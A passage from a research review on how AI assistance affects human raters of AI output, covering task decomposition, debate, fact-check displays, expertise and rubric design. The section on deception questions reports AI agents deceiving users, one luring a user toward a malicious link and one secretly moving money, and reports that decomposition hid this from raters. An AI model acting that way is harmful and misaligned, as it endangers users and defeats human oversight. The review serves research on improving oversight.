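In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) had people check an estimate that someone else had supplied, which is closer to a rater's work. After training, people could produce complete and useful breakdowns of their own, but false beliefs about the facts they put into them could seriously bias the result. A rater who splits an AI's answer sensibly may still approve a false claim that matches their own mistaken beliefs.

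### Why scalable oversight relies on decomposition

If an AI's output is too long or difficult for anyone to judge as a whole, people may still be able to judge its parts. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to books in *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Their model summarised short passages, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer stretches, and so on up to the whole book. A person could judge each summary against the short text it was based on, without having to read the book.

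This method relies on good parts making a good whole. In a detective novel, a summary of the second chapter might reasonably leave out a glove on the stairs. If the glove identifies the murderer, no later summary can recover it, even though every rater judged correctly.

Small mistakes in checking can also accumulate. Suppose a rater approves a ten-step proof only if they judge every step correct, and they wrongly reject 5% of correct steps. If those mistakes are independent, the rater will reject about 40% of correct proofs, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. An expert who can see that the whole argument works may do better without the step-by-step rule.

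### Programmers with and without a breakdown

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured how task decomposition affected experts and non-experts. Participants repaired faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. The 11 experts could solve the hardest problems on the practice site LeetCode, and six had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve its medium problems but rarely its hard ones.

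A breakdown here is the same program rewritten as a set of short functions, each with a description of its subtask. To find out which breakdowns help, the researchers had people repair programs that models had split in different ways. They scored each breakdown by its "assistive value",

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(A_t) dt,

where eval(A_t) is the share of test cases that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t. If a program passes half its tests for the first ten minutes and all of them for the next ten, its value over 20 minutes is 5 + 10 = 15, out of a possible 20. The measure therefore rewards both speed and success.

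The people who repaired the programs also explained what had helped or hindered them. The researchers gave GPT-4 five pairs of good and bad breakdowns, along with these comments. GPT-4 then criticised a first breakdown of each new program, rewrote it and picked the most promising version. The final test used 30 problems.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Programs fully repaired, original version | 30.0% | 56.7% |
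| Programs fully repaired, with breakdown | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Gain in percentage points | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Share of failures removed | 48% | 77% |
| Speed-up | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |

Both groups repaired significantly more programs with the breakdown, and non-experts with it did slightly better than experts without it. The two groups gained equally in percentage points, but the breakdown removed a larger share of experts' failures and increased non-experts' speed more. There is no sign that it hindered experts, although Wen and colleagues did not report a test of whether the two groups' gains differed.

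The breakdown helped little with easy problems, which matches the results for numerical estimates. The hard problems were hard for the experts too, who failed to repair 43% of the original programs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of making experts go through a breakdown of a program they already understand.

Repairing a program also differs from rating one. Participants could run tests and submit their code as often as they liked, so they found out whether a change had worked. Raters usually get no such feedback. Wen and colleagues did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and their non-experts were still competent programmers.

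How the task was split also mattered. A mechanical rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function produced the most pieces, but it did not help people much. Programmers who compared two breakdowns without using them picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 did so 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. Developers should therefore test a breakdown on raters instead of asking them which one they prefer.

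### When an AI splits the question and combines the answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried decomposition on a much wider range of questions. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing sets, covering expert knowledge, facts, long texts, puzzles and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The raters came from a pool of fact-checkers on the online platform Prolific. They had practice evaluating AI models, but the researchers did not select them for knowledge of the subjects.

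GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers left out one set of questions on which it was almost always right. On 952 test questions from the remaining sets, the model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

The researchers then tested assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident in its answer, taking the lowest tenth of most sets and the lowest fifth of one. Of these 191 questions, they used 69 for calibration and 122 for the results below.

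With the subtask method, each question went through four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini split it into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each subtask and gave a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Raters had to answer the subtasks with a confidence below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the others if they wished.
4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

Raters using this method never gave the final verdict. It is also unclear how independent their answers were of the AI's. The paper describes an interface that shows the AI's proposed answer beside each subtask, but its analysis of over-reliance assumes that raters did not see these answers.

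In a separate condition, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then answered the whole question themselves. The table shows the accuracy of majority answers.

| Set (number of questions) | Raters alone | Subtasks | Two candidate answers | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: facts to look up (20) | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY: questions on long texts (16) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
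| Humanity's Last Exam: specialist questions (11) | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench: mostly reasoning puzzles (46) | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science (12) | 50.0% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Hidden Agenda: deception (7) | 57.1% | 0% | 100% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena: deception (6) | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies: deception (4) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |
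| All (122) | 35.2% | 29.5% | 38.5% | 37.7% |

Subtasks raised accuracy by 10, 25 and 18 points on the first three sets. These gains are two, four and two more correct answers, so chance could easily explain much of them.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gain on FACTS Search to the type of question. To identify a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events, a rater can look up each fact separately and the model can combine them. The two correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam also came from questions that raters could turn into specific searches, such as one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata.

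We can learn little about human judgement from the gain on QuALITY, because raters had to answer only 0.5% of its subtasks and the final accuracy was the same as the AI's own. The simplest explanation is that the AI answered almost everything, though Xu and colleagues suggest that the breakdown focused attention on the right passages.

### How the deception question disappeared

On the deception sets, raters read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and had to say whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. Unaided raters got 9 of the 17 questions right. With subtasks, every answer was wrong. (The paper's introduction describes this as a change of zero points, but its tables show that accuracy itself was zero.)

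According to Xu and colleagues, the model split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question about the AI's behaviour. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model's confidence was high on all 14, so the raters received no questions.

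This explanation is convincing for those cases, but a score of 0 out of 17 is strange for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the conversations in the three full sets were honest, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" should normally get some right. Either nearly all 17 were deceptive, or some of the combined answers did not address the question. In the second case, an instruction to answer yes or no might have prevented part of the failure.

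The overall loss comes entirely from the deception questions. On the other 105 questions, unaided raters got 34 right and the subtask method got 36. Within those 105, however, the number of correct answers on GPQA Diamond fell from six unaided to one with subtasks. Those questions often require a person to consider several technical constraints together, and on some of them the AI answered every subtask confidently but wrongly. The unaided score of six may also be too high, because the correct option always came first in that set and raters chose the first option unusually often.

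### Showing raters two candidate answers

Showing raters two possible answers without splitting the question worked somewhat better. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly by itself, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI had been wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change.

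Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI's own answer was wrong. But they did no worse on those questions than raters without suggestions, so the aid did not mislead them on average. It did mislead them on some questions, such as the 15 out of 191 on which both suggestions were wrong and most aided raters erred, although most unaided raters were right. Many of these 15 were tedious problems or questions about things like humour. But on long texts, a suggested answer often helped because raters then knew what to look for.

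### What experts might do differently

Xu and colleagues did not test subject experts and say the results could differ greatly with them, especially on GPQA Diamond. A chemist might correct the AI's confident mistakes in individual subtasks, which would make decomposition more useful to experts than to novices. But a chemist might also solve the whole problem faster and more accurately without decomposition.

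Expertise would not make up for a breakdown that leaves out the question that decides the answer. A security specialist would probably notice the malicious link in the gardening conversation, but could report it only by writing it into a subtask about weeds. Xu and colleagues propose requiring every breakdown to include the deciding step, and showing raters the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The highlights would be a form of AI assistance, as are AI-written lists of questions for a rater to research ("Does help from an AI stop helping as raters get better?"). Experts who can see the whole conversation could still act on something the AI had failed to highlight.

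## Does help from an AI stop helping as raters get better?

An AI can also help without splitting up the judgement, by offering material that the rater is free to reject. The danger is over-reliance, where raters follow the AI when it is wrong and do worse than they would have without it. Raters who know little have the most to gain from this help but are also the least likely to notice its mistakes, so it may not help even them.

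### Raters who know little about the subject

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers in fields most of them didn't know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly three quarters of them. A rater who always accepted the AI's answer would therefore score 75%.

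In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Before the chat, a random half read a very short form of debate, made up of two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
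| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

People did much better after the chat than before it, but those who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than they would have done by accepting every answer from GPT-3.5. Reading the arguments made people more cautious but brought no significant overall gain. Without the arguments, the chat moved people towards GPT-3.5's answer by enough to take someone from 50% to 83% sure of it, compared with 50% to 74% for those who had read them. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

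Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. People can spot a contradiction without knowing about surgery, but this would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

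Other research on debate is mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. According to Jain and colleagues, debate has helped judges when the AI knows something they do not, but has helped little otherwise. That would make debate less useful to experts, who already know more of what the debaters could tell them.

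Many of these studies also compare debate with a weak alternative, a single adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is no better than tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues argue that protocols should have to beat a model that argues for its own answer. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with a protocol than with a leading AI model that advised them this way.

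### More time, more money and a list of questions

The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers judged 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They first said how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did their research. A random half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide that research. For example, one problem asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4's questions suggested looking up *klaku* and *krixa*, the two words that differed between the translations.

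The list did not help. People who had it got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = .027). Among the 39 in the second wave, the two groups did about equally well (75% with the list against 74% without). Between the waves, the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for correct answers and began letting people stop once further research seemed pointless. These changes may have removed the harm, or the second wave may have been too small to detect it.

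The list also made people less willing to accept GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less willing when it was wrong. The quality of the list may partly explain this. In the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), specialists examined the lists for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

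Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues caution that this bias may be weaker among experts, because a lawyer, for example, would have a better idea of which source might contradict the answer. A few participants had professional experience or training in law or medicine. Experience did not predict accuracy, but the researchers did not report whether the list affected these people differently.

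Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer or the list. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. The two best got 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The two worst got 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may therefore have helped the weakest researchers and hindered the strongest.

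If GPT-4's answers made no difference and the ten were otherwise like the 106, the chance that the best two of all 116 people would both be among the ten is 45 in 6,670, or less than 1%. However, the researchers did not assign the ten at random, and anyone would notice this pattern only after seeing the results. Nobody tested the top two with GPT-4's answers on screen.

### How an earlier study got better results

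*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found large benefits from simply talking to a chatbot. People answered multiple-choice questions with or without help from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of mostly specialised exam questions. Others came from QuALITY and concerned stories of about 5,000 words, which people had five minutes to look through.

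| | Exam questions | Questions on stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model clearly beat both people alone and the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited this partly to clever questioning, such as asking about each option separately to expose inconsistencies. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who got an exam question right had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got one wrong (5.6). They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The number of messages is weak evidence for this, because people may also ask more when a question is hard.

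A rough calculation shows that this strategy would be enough to explain the result. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guess among the four options on the others. Their accuracy alone is then k + (1 − k)/4, which equals 57.2% if k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, their accuracy is

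k + (1 − k) × 0.572 = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

This nearly matches the 75.4% that people achieved, although the calculation assumes nobody checks the model's output. For the stories, the same method predicts 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Participants in that task reported asking the model for quotations and then finding them in the text, so they probably did some real checking. The reanalysis likewise found no link between accuracy and the number of messages for the stories.

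If m is the model's accuracy, the strategy gains (1 − k) × (m − 0.25). The gain shrinks as people know more, but it cannot become negative as long as the model does better than guessing. Raters who can tell what they know should therefore benefit less from an AI as they improve, but its help would lower their accuracy only if they gave up right answers.

Bowman and colleagues had two participants who could have shown whether an AI's help stops helping better raters. Each task began with five people, one of whom did far better than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Both also beat the model. The researchers left them out of the results because the design requires people who lack something the model can provide. By the formula, the participant with 84% would gain about 7 points from the model, compared with 18 for the others. A lower score with the model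 would have been evidence that someone who knew better had relied on it too much.

### Ten ways to show a fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of presenting the same AI's work to raters. The raters judged whether a single sentence from a reply by Google's Gemini was accurate. One example was the claim that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. The gold label was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

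The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided raters. The researchers therefore wanted to use people only where the assistant was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time. They asked whether it could still help people who were already more accurate than it was on these sentences.

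Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people, each rated sentences under a different condition. One group had no help. One saw only search results, and another saw search results with the selected quotations. Six saw combinations that included the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of two complete fact-checks, one in favor of the sentence's accuracy and one against it.

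The table shows accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% figure can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only the display with search results and quotations was significantly better than no help (p = .023). Reasoning and a verdict helped raters most when the assistant was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations let raters benefit from the assistant's search and still draw their own conclusions. A wrong verdict can also rest on good quotations, which would explain why raters did no worse when they saw only those quotations.

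Extra time can't be the whole explanation. All the displays slowed raters down, and those with only search results took the longest, but their accuracy was just 68.7%. Raters in the debate condition were 64.9% accurate, not significantly different from raters with no help. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they didn't learn much from it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

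Showing raters more than quotations would help more if the assistant were more accurate. Compared with quotations alone, adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, showing all three would give higher average accuracy once the assistant was right on more than about 74% of sentences. Today's models are much more accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so showing their verdicts might well raise average accuracy. But raters would still miss more than half of the assistant's remaining mistakes, which human oversight is supposed to catch.

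The value of help may also depend on how hard raters try. In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the assistant had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%). The advantage of having quotations fell from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. Even with the bonus on offer, raters who saw a verdict with its reasoning still followed it when it was wrong.

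### The same pool of raters after more practice

The researchers later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking for this project and others. An average of 471 people took part in each condition. Unaided raters had become more accurate on the full set. The table compares the two waves on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | Less practised | More practised |
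|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3%, significantly better than no help | No significant difference from no help |
| Everything, including verdict and confidence | No significant difference from no help | 70.0%, significantly worse than no help (p = .004) |

This is the closest thing to an expertise reversal in research on AI oversight, but it is not quite one, because no single display helped the less practised raters and harmed the more practised ones. The results for the quotations are consistent with a benefit that shrank as raters gained practice, while the fullest display went from having no clear effect to doing harm. Jain and colleagues also don't report directly testing whether either display's effect changed between the waves.

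More practised raters were about as accurate without help as less practised raters had been with quotations (74.1% against 73.3%). This suggests that the more practised raters may have learned to find similar sources themselves, which would make the quotations redundant.

With the fullest display, the more practised raters scored 70.0%, and the reported statistics suggest that the less practised raters had scored between 67% and 71%. Practice therefore raised accuracy by at most 3 points among people who could see everything the assistant had produced, compared with almost 7 points among people working alone. The practised raters who saw the full display may have stopped using their new skills once they had a verdict to read. Cognitive load theory offers a different explanation, that experts struggle because they keep comparing the guidance with what they know.

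The harm may have another explanation. In the earlier wave, raters saw only sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or less. In the later wave, they saw the whole set, on which the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. People who had just checked several correct verdicts had good reason to trust the next one, even when it was wrong. If so, the fullest display might have harmed beginners in the later wave too.

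No one randomly assigned raters to get more practice. In the later wave, people could also join more than one condition, and some of the unaided raters may have learned good habits from the assistant's fact-checks.

Above all, these raters had gained practice at fact-checking, which teaches people where to look, rather than knowledge of a subject. A physician who reads a wrong verdict on a drug interaction may know it is wrong before looking anything up. Such an expert may therefore be harder to mislead than even a very practised fact-checker, but Jain and colleagues did not test this.

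### Better than the rater, or better than the AI?

The largest review of the field seems to point in the opposite direction, suggesting that strong raters are the ones who work well with an AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination usually beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

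Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what each study compares the combination with. The figures below are invented.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% | 85% |
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| Person with AI | 72% | 88% |
| Gain over the person alone | +12 | +3 |
| Gain over the better of the two | −3 | +3 |

The AI improves on the novice's solo performance by four times as much as on the expert's, but only the expert and AI together do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* calls a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both the person alone and the AI alone "synergy". An expertise reversal concerns augmentation, because it is about how an aid affects the rater who uses it. Vaccaro's finding about stronger humans concerns synergy, so it is compatible with a benefit that shrinks as raters improve.

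Outperforming the AI is also different from being an expert, because it depends on how good the AI is as well as how skilled the person is. The comparison is between experiments with different tasks and AI systems, not between novices and experts who had the same help. The pattern also has exceptions. In the Google DeepMind study, the practised raters were about 14 points more accurate than the assistant on the difficult sentences, but the fullest display still made them worse.

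If a person has to approve every rating, the developer needs to know whether the AI improves that person's work. If the AI could do the rating alone, the developer also needs to know whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI. The answers can differ, as they did for OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques of computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform it. They add that a mixed team might still be harder to fool, because people and AI have different weaknesses. For example, an AI critic that finds more real faults also tends to report more imaginary ones.

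A rater can also be accurate without providing any oversight. In the experiment with the freelancers, someone who approved everything GPT-4 wrote would have scored 75%, slightly more than the average in either group. Those ratings would be useless for training because they would not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Studies should therefore report how accurate raters are when the AI is wrong, as well as on average.

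Raters might learn when to distrust an AI if they found out which of their verdicts were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies behind Vaccaro's review. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcome, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they received explanations but no feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Other differences between the studies may explain this pattern. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every question, but their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of their work.

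### Experts who give their own score first

Few experiments have tested AI assistance on experts. In one, from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with a degree and teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and reasons from EduPanel, an AI judge based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and could change their own scores.

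The experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Eight of the 12 improved and none became noticeably worse, so there is no sign of a reversal. Their agreement also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. But no comparison group reconsidered its scores without the AI, and a second look might have helped by itself. The gold labels also came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used labels based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

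The teaching experts did not always know the subject. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The experts were novices on this point, and EduPanel supplied knowledge they lacked by identifying the mistake.

The researchers also replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. After discarding unclear cases, they had 26 planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off.

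The 12 experts missed more than half of the planted errors but rarely followed them. They gave 312 ratings with a planted error in view and changed about a fifth of them. Of those changes, 17% moved towards the false score, or about 11 of the 312 ratings. The experts were just as reluctant to accept good advice, changing only 17% of their ratings when the AI was right.

The order of events may explain this caution. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind saw the AI's verdict before they gave their own, whereas these experts had already committed to a score. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI advice less blindly if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The cardiology fellows also made an initial decision before they used their checklist.

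But the freelancers who judged questions on law, surgery and Lojban also had to state their own view before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in that answer when it was wrong. Most had started with little more than a guess. Asking for a verdict first may therefore help experts, who have reasons for their first answer, more than novices. To test this, researchers would have to vary the order for both groups, with the same AI and the same answers to judge.

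## How can a rating scheme be matched to the rater's skill?

A developer who suspects that a checklist helps lay raters but hinders lawyers can keep it and have the lawyers reach their own verdict before they see it, as the cardiology fellows did. An AI assistant can also show the lawyers evidence without a verdict. Other designs change how much guidance raters get, who combines the parts of the judgement, or which question each rater has to answer. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from teaching, hiring and grading, and few of the studies compare novices with experts.

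### Withdrawing guidance as skill grows

Teachers sometimes remove guidance gradually, which researchers call fading. A student studies a fully solved problem, then completes one with the last step missing, then one with two steps missing, and finally solves a whole problem alone. Fixed fading removes the steps on a schedule, while adaptive fading removes a step only once the student has shown that they can do it.

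A new rater of tax memos could likewise start with a full checklist. Occasionally, they would judge a memo with planted errors without the checklist. If they caught a type of error, software would remove the checklist item for it, then restore the item if they later missed an error of that type. The rater would still decide every verdict.

One computer tutorial for high school algebra worked much like this. It showed students an equation and asked only for their first step, because students who know the method can skip several steps at once. The tutorial combined these answers with the students' ratings of difficulty to decide how much guidance to give next. Each student in a comparison group received the same sequence of lessons as a student in the adaptive group, so both groups had the same guidance overall, but only the adaptive group's guidance was matched to each student's skill. The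 adaptive group gained more knowledge, with an effect size of 0.55.

High school students learning to analyse electrical circuits also scored higher with adaptive fading than with fixed fading, on both familiar and new problems, and needed no extra time. A single fading schedule may not suit everyone, since engineering students who already knew more about circuits did better when guidance faded quickly, while those who knew less did better when it faded slowly.

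Fading does not always help in ordinary classes. *Testing the ecological validity of faded worked examples in algebra* describes a trial in which 135 undergraduates did four weekly homework assignments. Students who just solved problems outperformed those who were given faded examples and prompts to explain their reasoning. The prompts may have caused the difference.

These experiments all measured learning, but a developer who wants accurate verdicts now has no reason to withdraw a checklist that still works. Dropping each item once the rater has shown the relevant knowledge could also remove a useful reminder, and the checklist served the cardiology fellows only as a reminder.

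### Scoring the parts first and judging the whole last

Another design keeps the structure but leaves the final verdict to the rater. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed it for company decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman worked on interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly, so he had interviewers score six traits separately, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive prediction made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

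The 2019 version, called the mediating assessments protocol, has three rules:

- Choose a handful of key attributes in advance.
- Score each attribute on its own evidence, without letting the other scores or other people's opinions influence it.
- Judge the whole only when all the scores are on display.

A lawyer using this protocol would score a memo's citations, reasoning and completeness, then review the scores and decide whether the memo is sound. No formula combines the scores, so the lawyer could reject a high-scoring memo because of a recent court ruling that none of the attributes covers. Kahneman and colleagues recommend first assessing any attribute that could settle the decision on its own.

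The army result doesn't show that delaying the overall judgement caused the improvement, because Kahneman changed the interview as well as the scoring. The article also doesn't compare experienced interviewers with inexperienced ones. One venture capital firm believes the protocol has led it to better investments, but measuring the effects will take years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The evidence for structured interviews in general is much stronger. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* reports that they were the strongest predictor of job performance in a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues. But structured interviews also standardise the questions candidates answer, whereas a rater usually judges a finished text.

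Scoring the parts first changes the overall judgement. In *The Effect of Scoring Order*, Singer and LeMahieu (2011) had experienced teachers score 257 school essays. Some gave only an overall score, some gave an overall score and then scored six traits such as organisation and word choice, and some scored the traits first. The teachers who scored the traits first gave significantly different overall scores on average. Those who gave the overall score before the traits were closer to the teachers who gave only an overall score.

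Singer and LeMahieu conclude that raters should give the overall score first, because they want it to be independent of the trait scores. Kahneman and colleagues instead want the separate scores to influence the overall judgement. The essays in Singer and LeMahieu's experiment had no gold labels, so it can't show which order is more accurate. Only six teachers scored the traits first, and the study included no novices.

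Whether raters should record their overall impression before or after using a checklist probably depends on how good their first impressions are. The army interviewers' impressions predicted little, so delaying them lost little. A tax lawyer's first impression of a memo may be worth recording before a checklist can change it. A developer can check how good raters' impressions are by comparing their unaided verdicts with gold labels.

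### Leaving the combination to a formula

Raters can also score the parts and let software combine the scores into a verdict. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared this method with expert judgement in 25 samples of workers and students (*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*). Experts and formulas used information such as test results and interviews to predict how well people would do. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and actual outcomes.

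| Outcome | Expert combines the information | Formula combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Results in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| University or school grades | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information the formula lacked. Even so, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students, in which the correlation with the outcome was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

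Some of the formulas had an advantage because researchers had fitted their weights to the same people whose results they were predicting. With the strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Developers who rate chatbot answers seldom have outcomes to fit weights to, so the most relevant samples are the eight in which the formula gave every score equal weight. It beat the experts in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17.

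Many of the scores in these formulas came from human judgement, for example from interviewers. Like the doctors who scored cancer biopsies, the experts made useful observations but combined them badly. The comparison included no novices, so it cannot show whether novices or experts gain more from a formula. It suggests that a developer should be cautious about letting experts override the total just because they are experts.

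A formula can use rules instead of or alongside a weighted sum. For example, a rule can fail any medical answer that contains dangerous advice, however well the answer scores on everything else. Kuncel and colleagues count decision trees, which apply such rules in sequence, as formulas. They also suggest using the averaged opinions of several experts to set weights when there are too few outcomes to calculate them.

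Separate ratings can also increase agreement between raters. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to use them for research proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore had people at scientific conferences give each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Agreement was higher with the five ratings in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. In a second experiment, on posters, agreement was again higher, but not significantly. Neither experiment measured accuracy, and some of the increase may come from averaging five ratings.

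Raters may dislike the method. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people evaluate colleges and job applicants with overall ratings and with separate ones. Participants in all three experiments preferred giving overall ratings, although separate ratings did better on most of the statistical measures. Separate ratings matched people's own choices between pairs of colleges better when there were 10 colleges to judge, but not when there were 60. Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights partly because executives reject them.

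A compromise is to collect an overall rating as well and average it with the rubric total. If the two have the same spread, the average has a correlation with the gold label of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the accuracies of the two scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. The table applies this to the three invented raters from the lens model example. It assumes that somebody applies the rubric perfectly and that the raters give their overall ratings before seeing it.

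| Rater | Overall rating | Rubric total | Average of the two |
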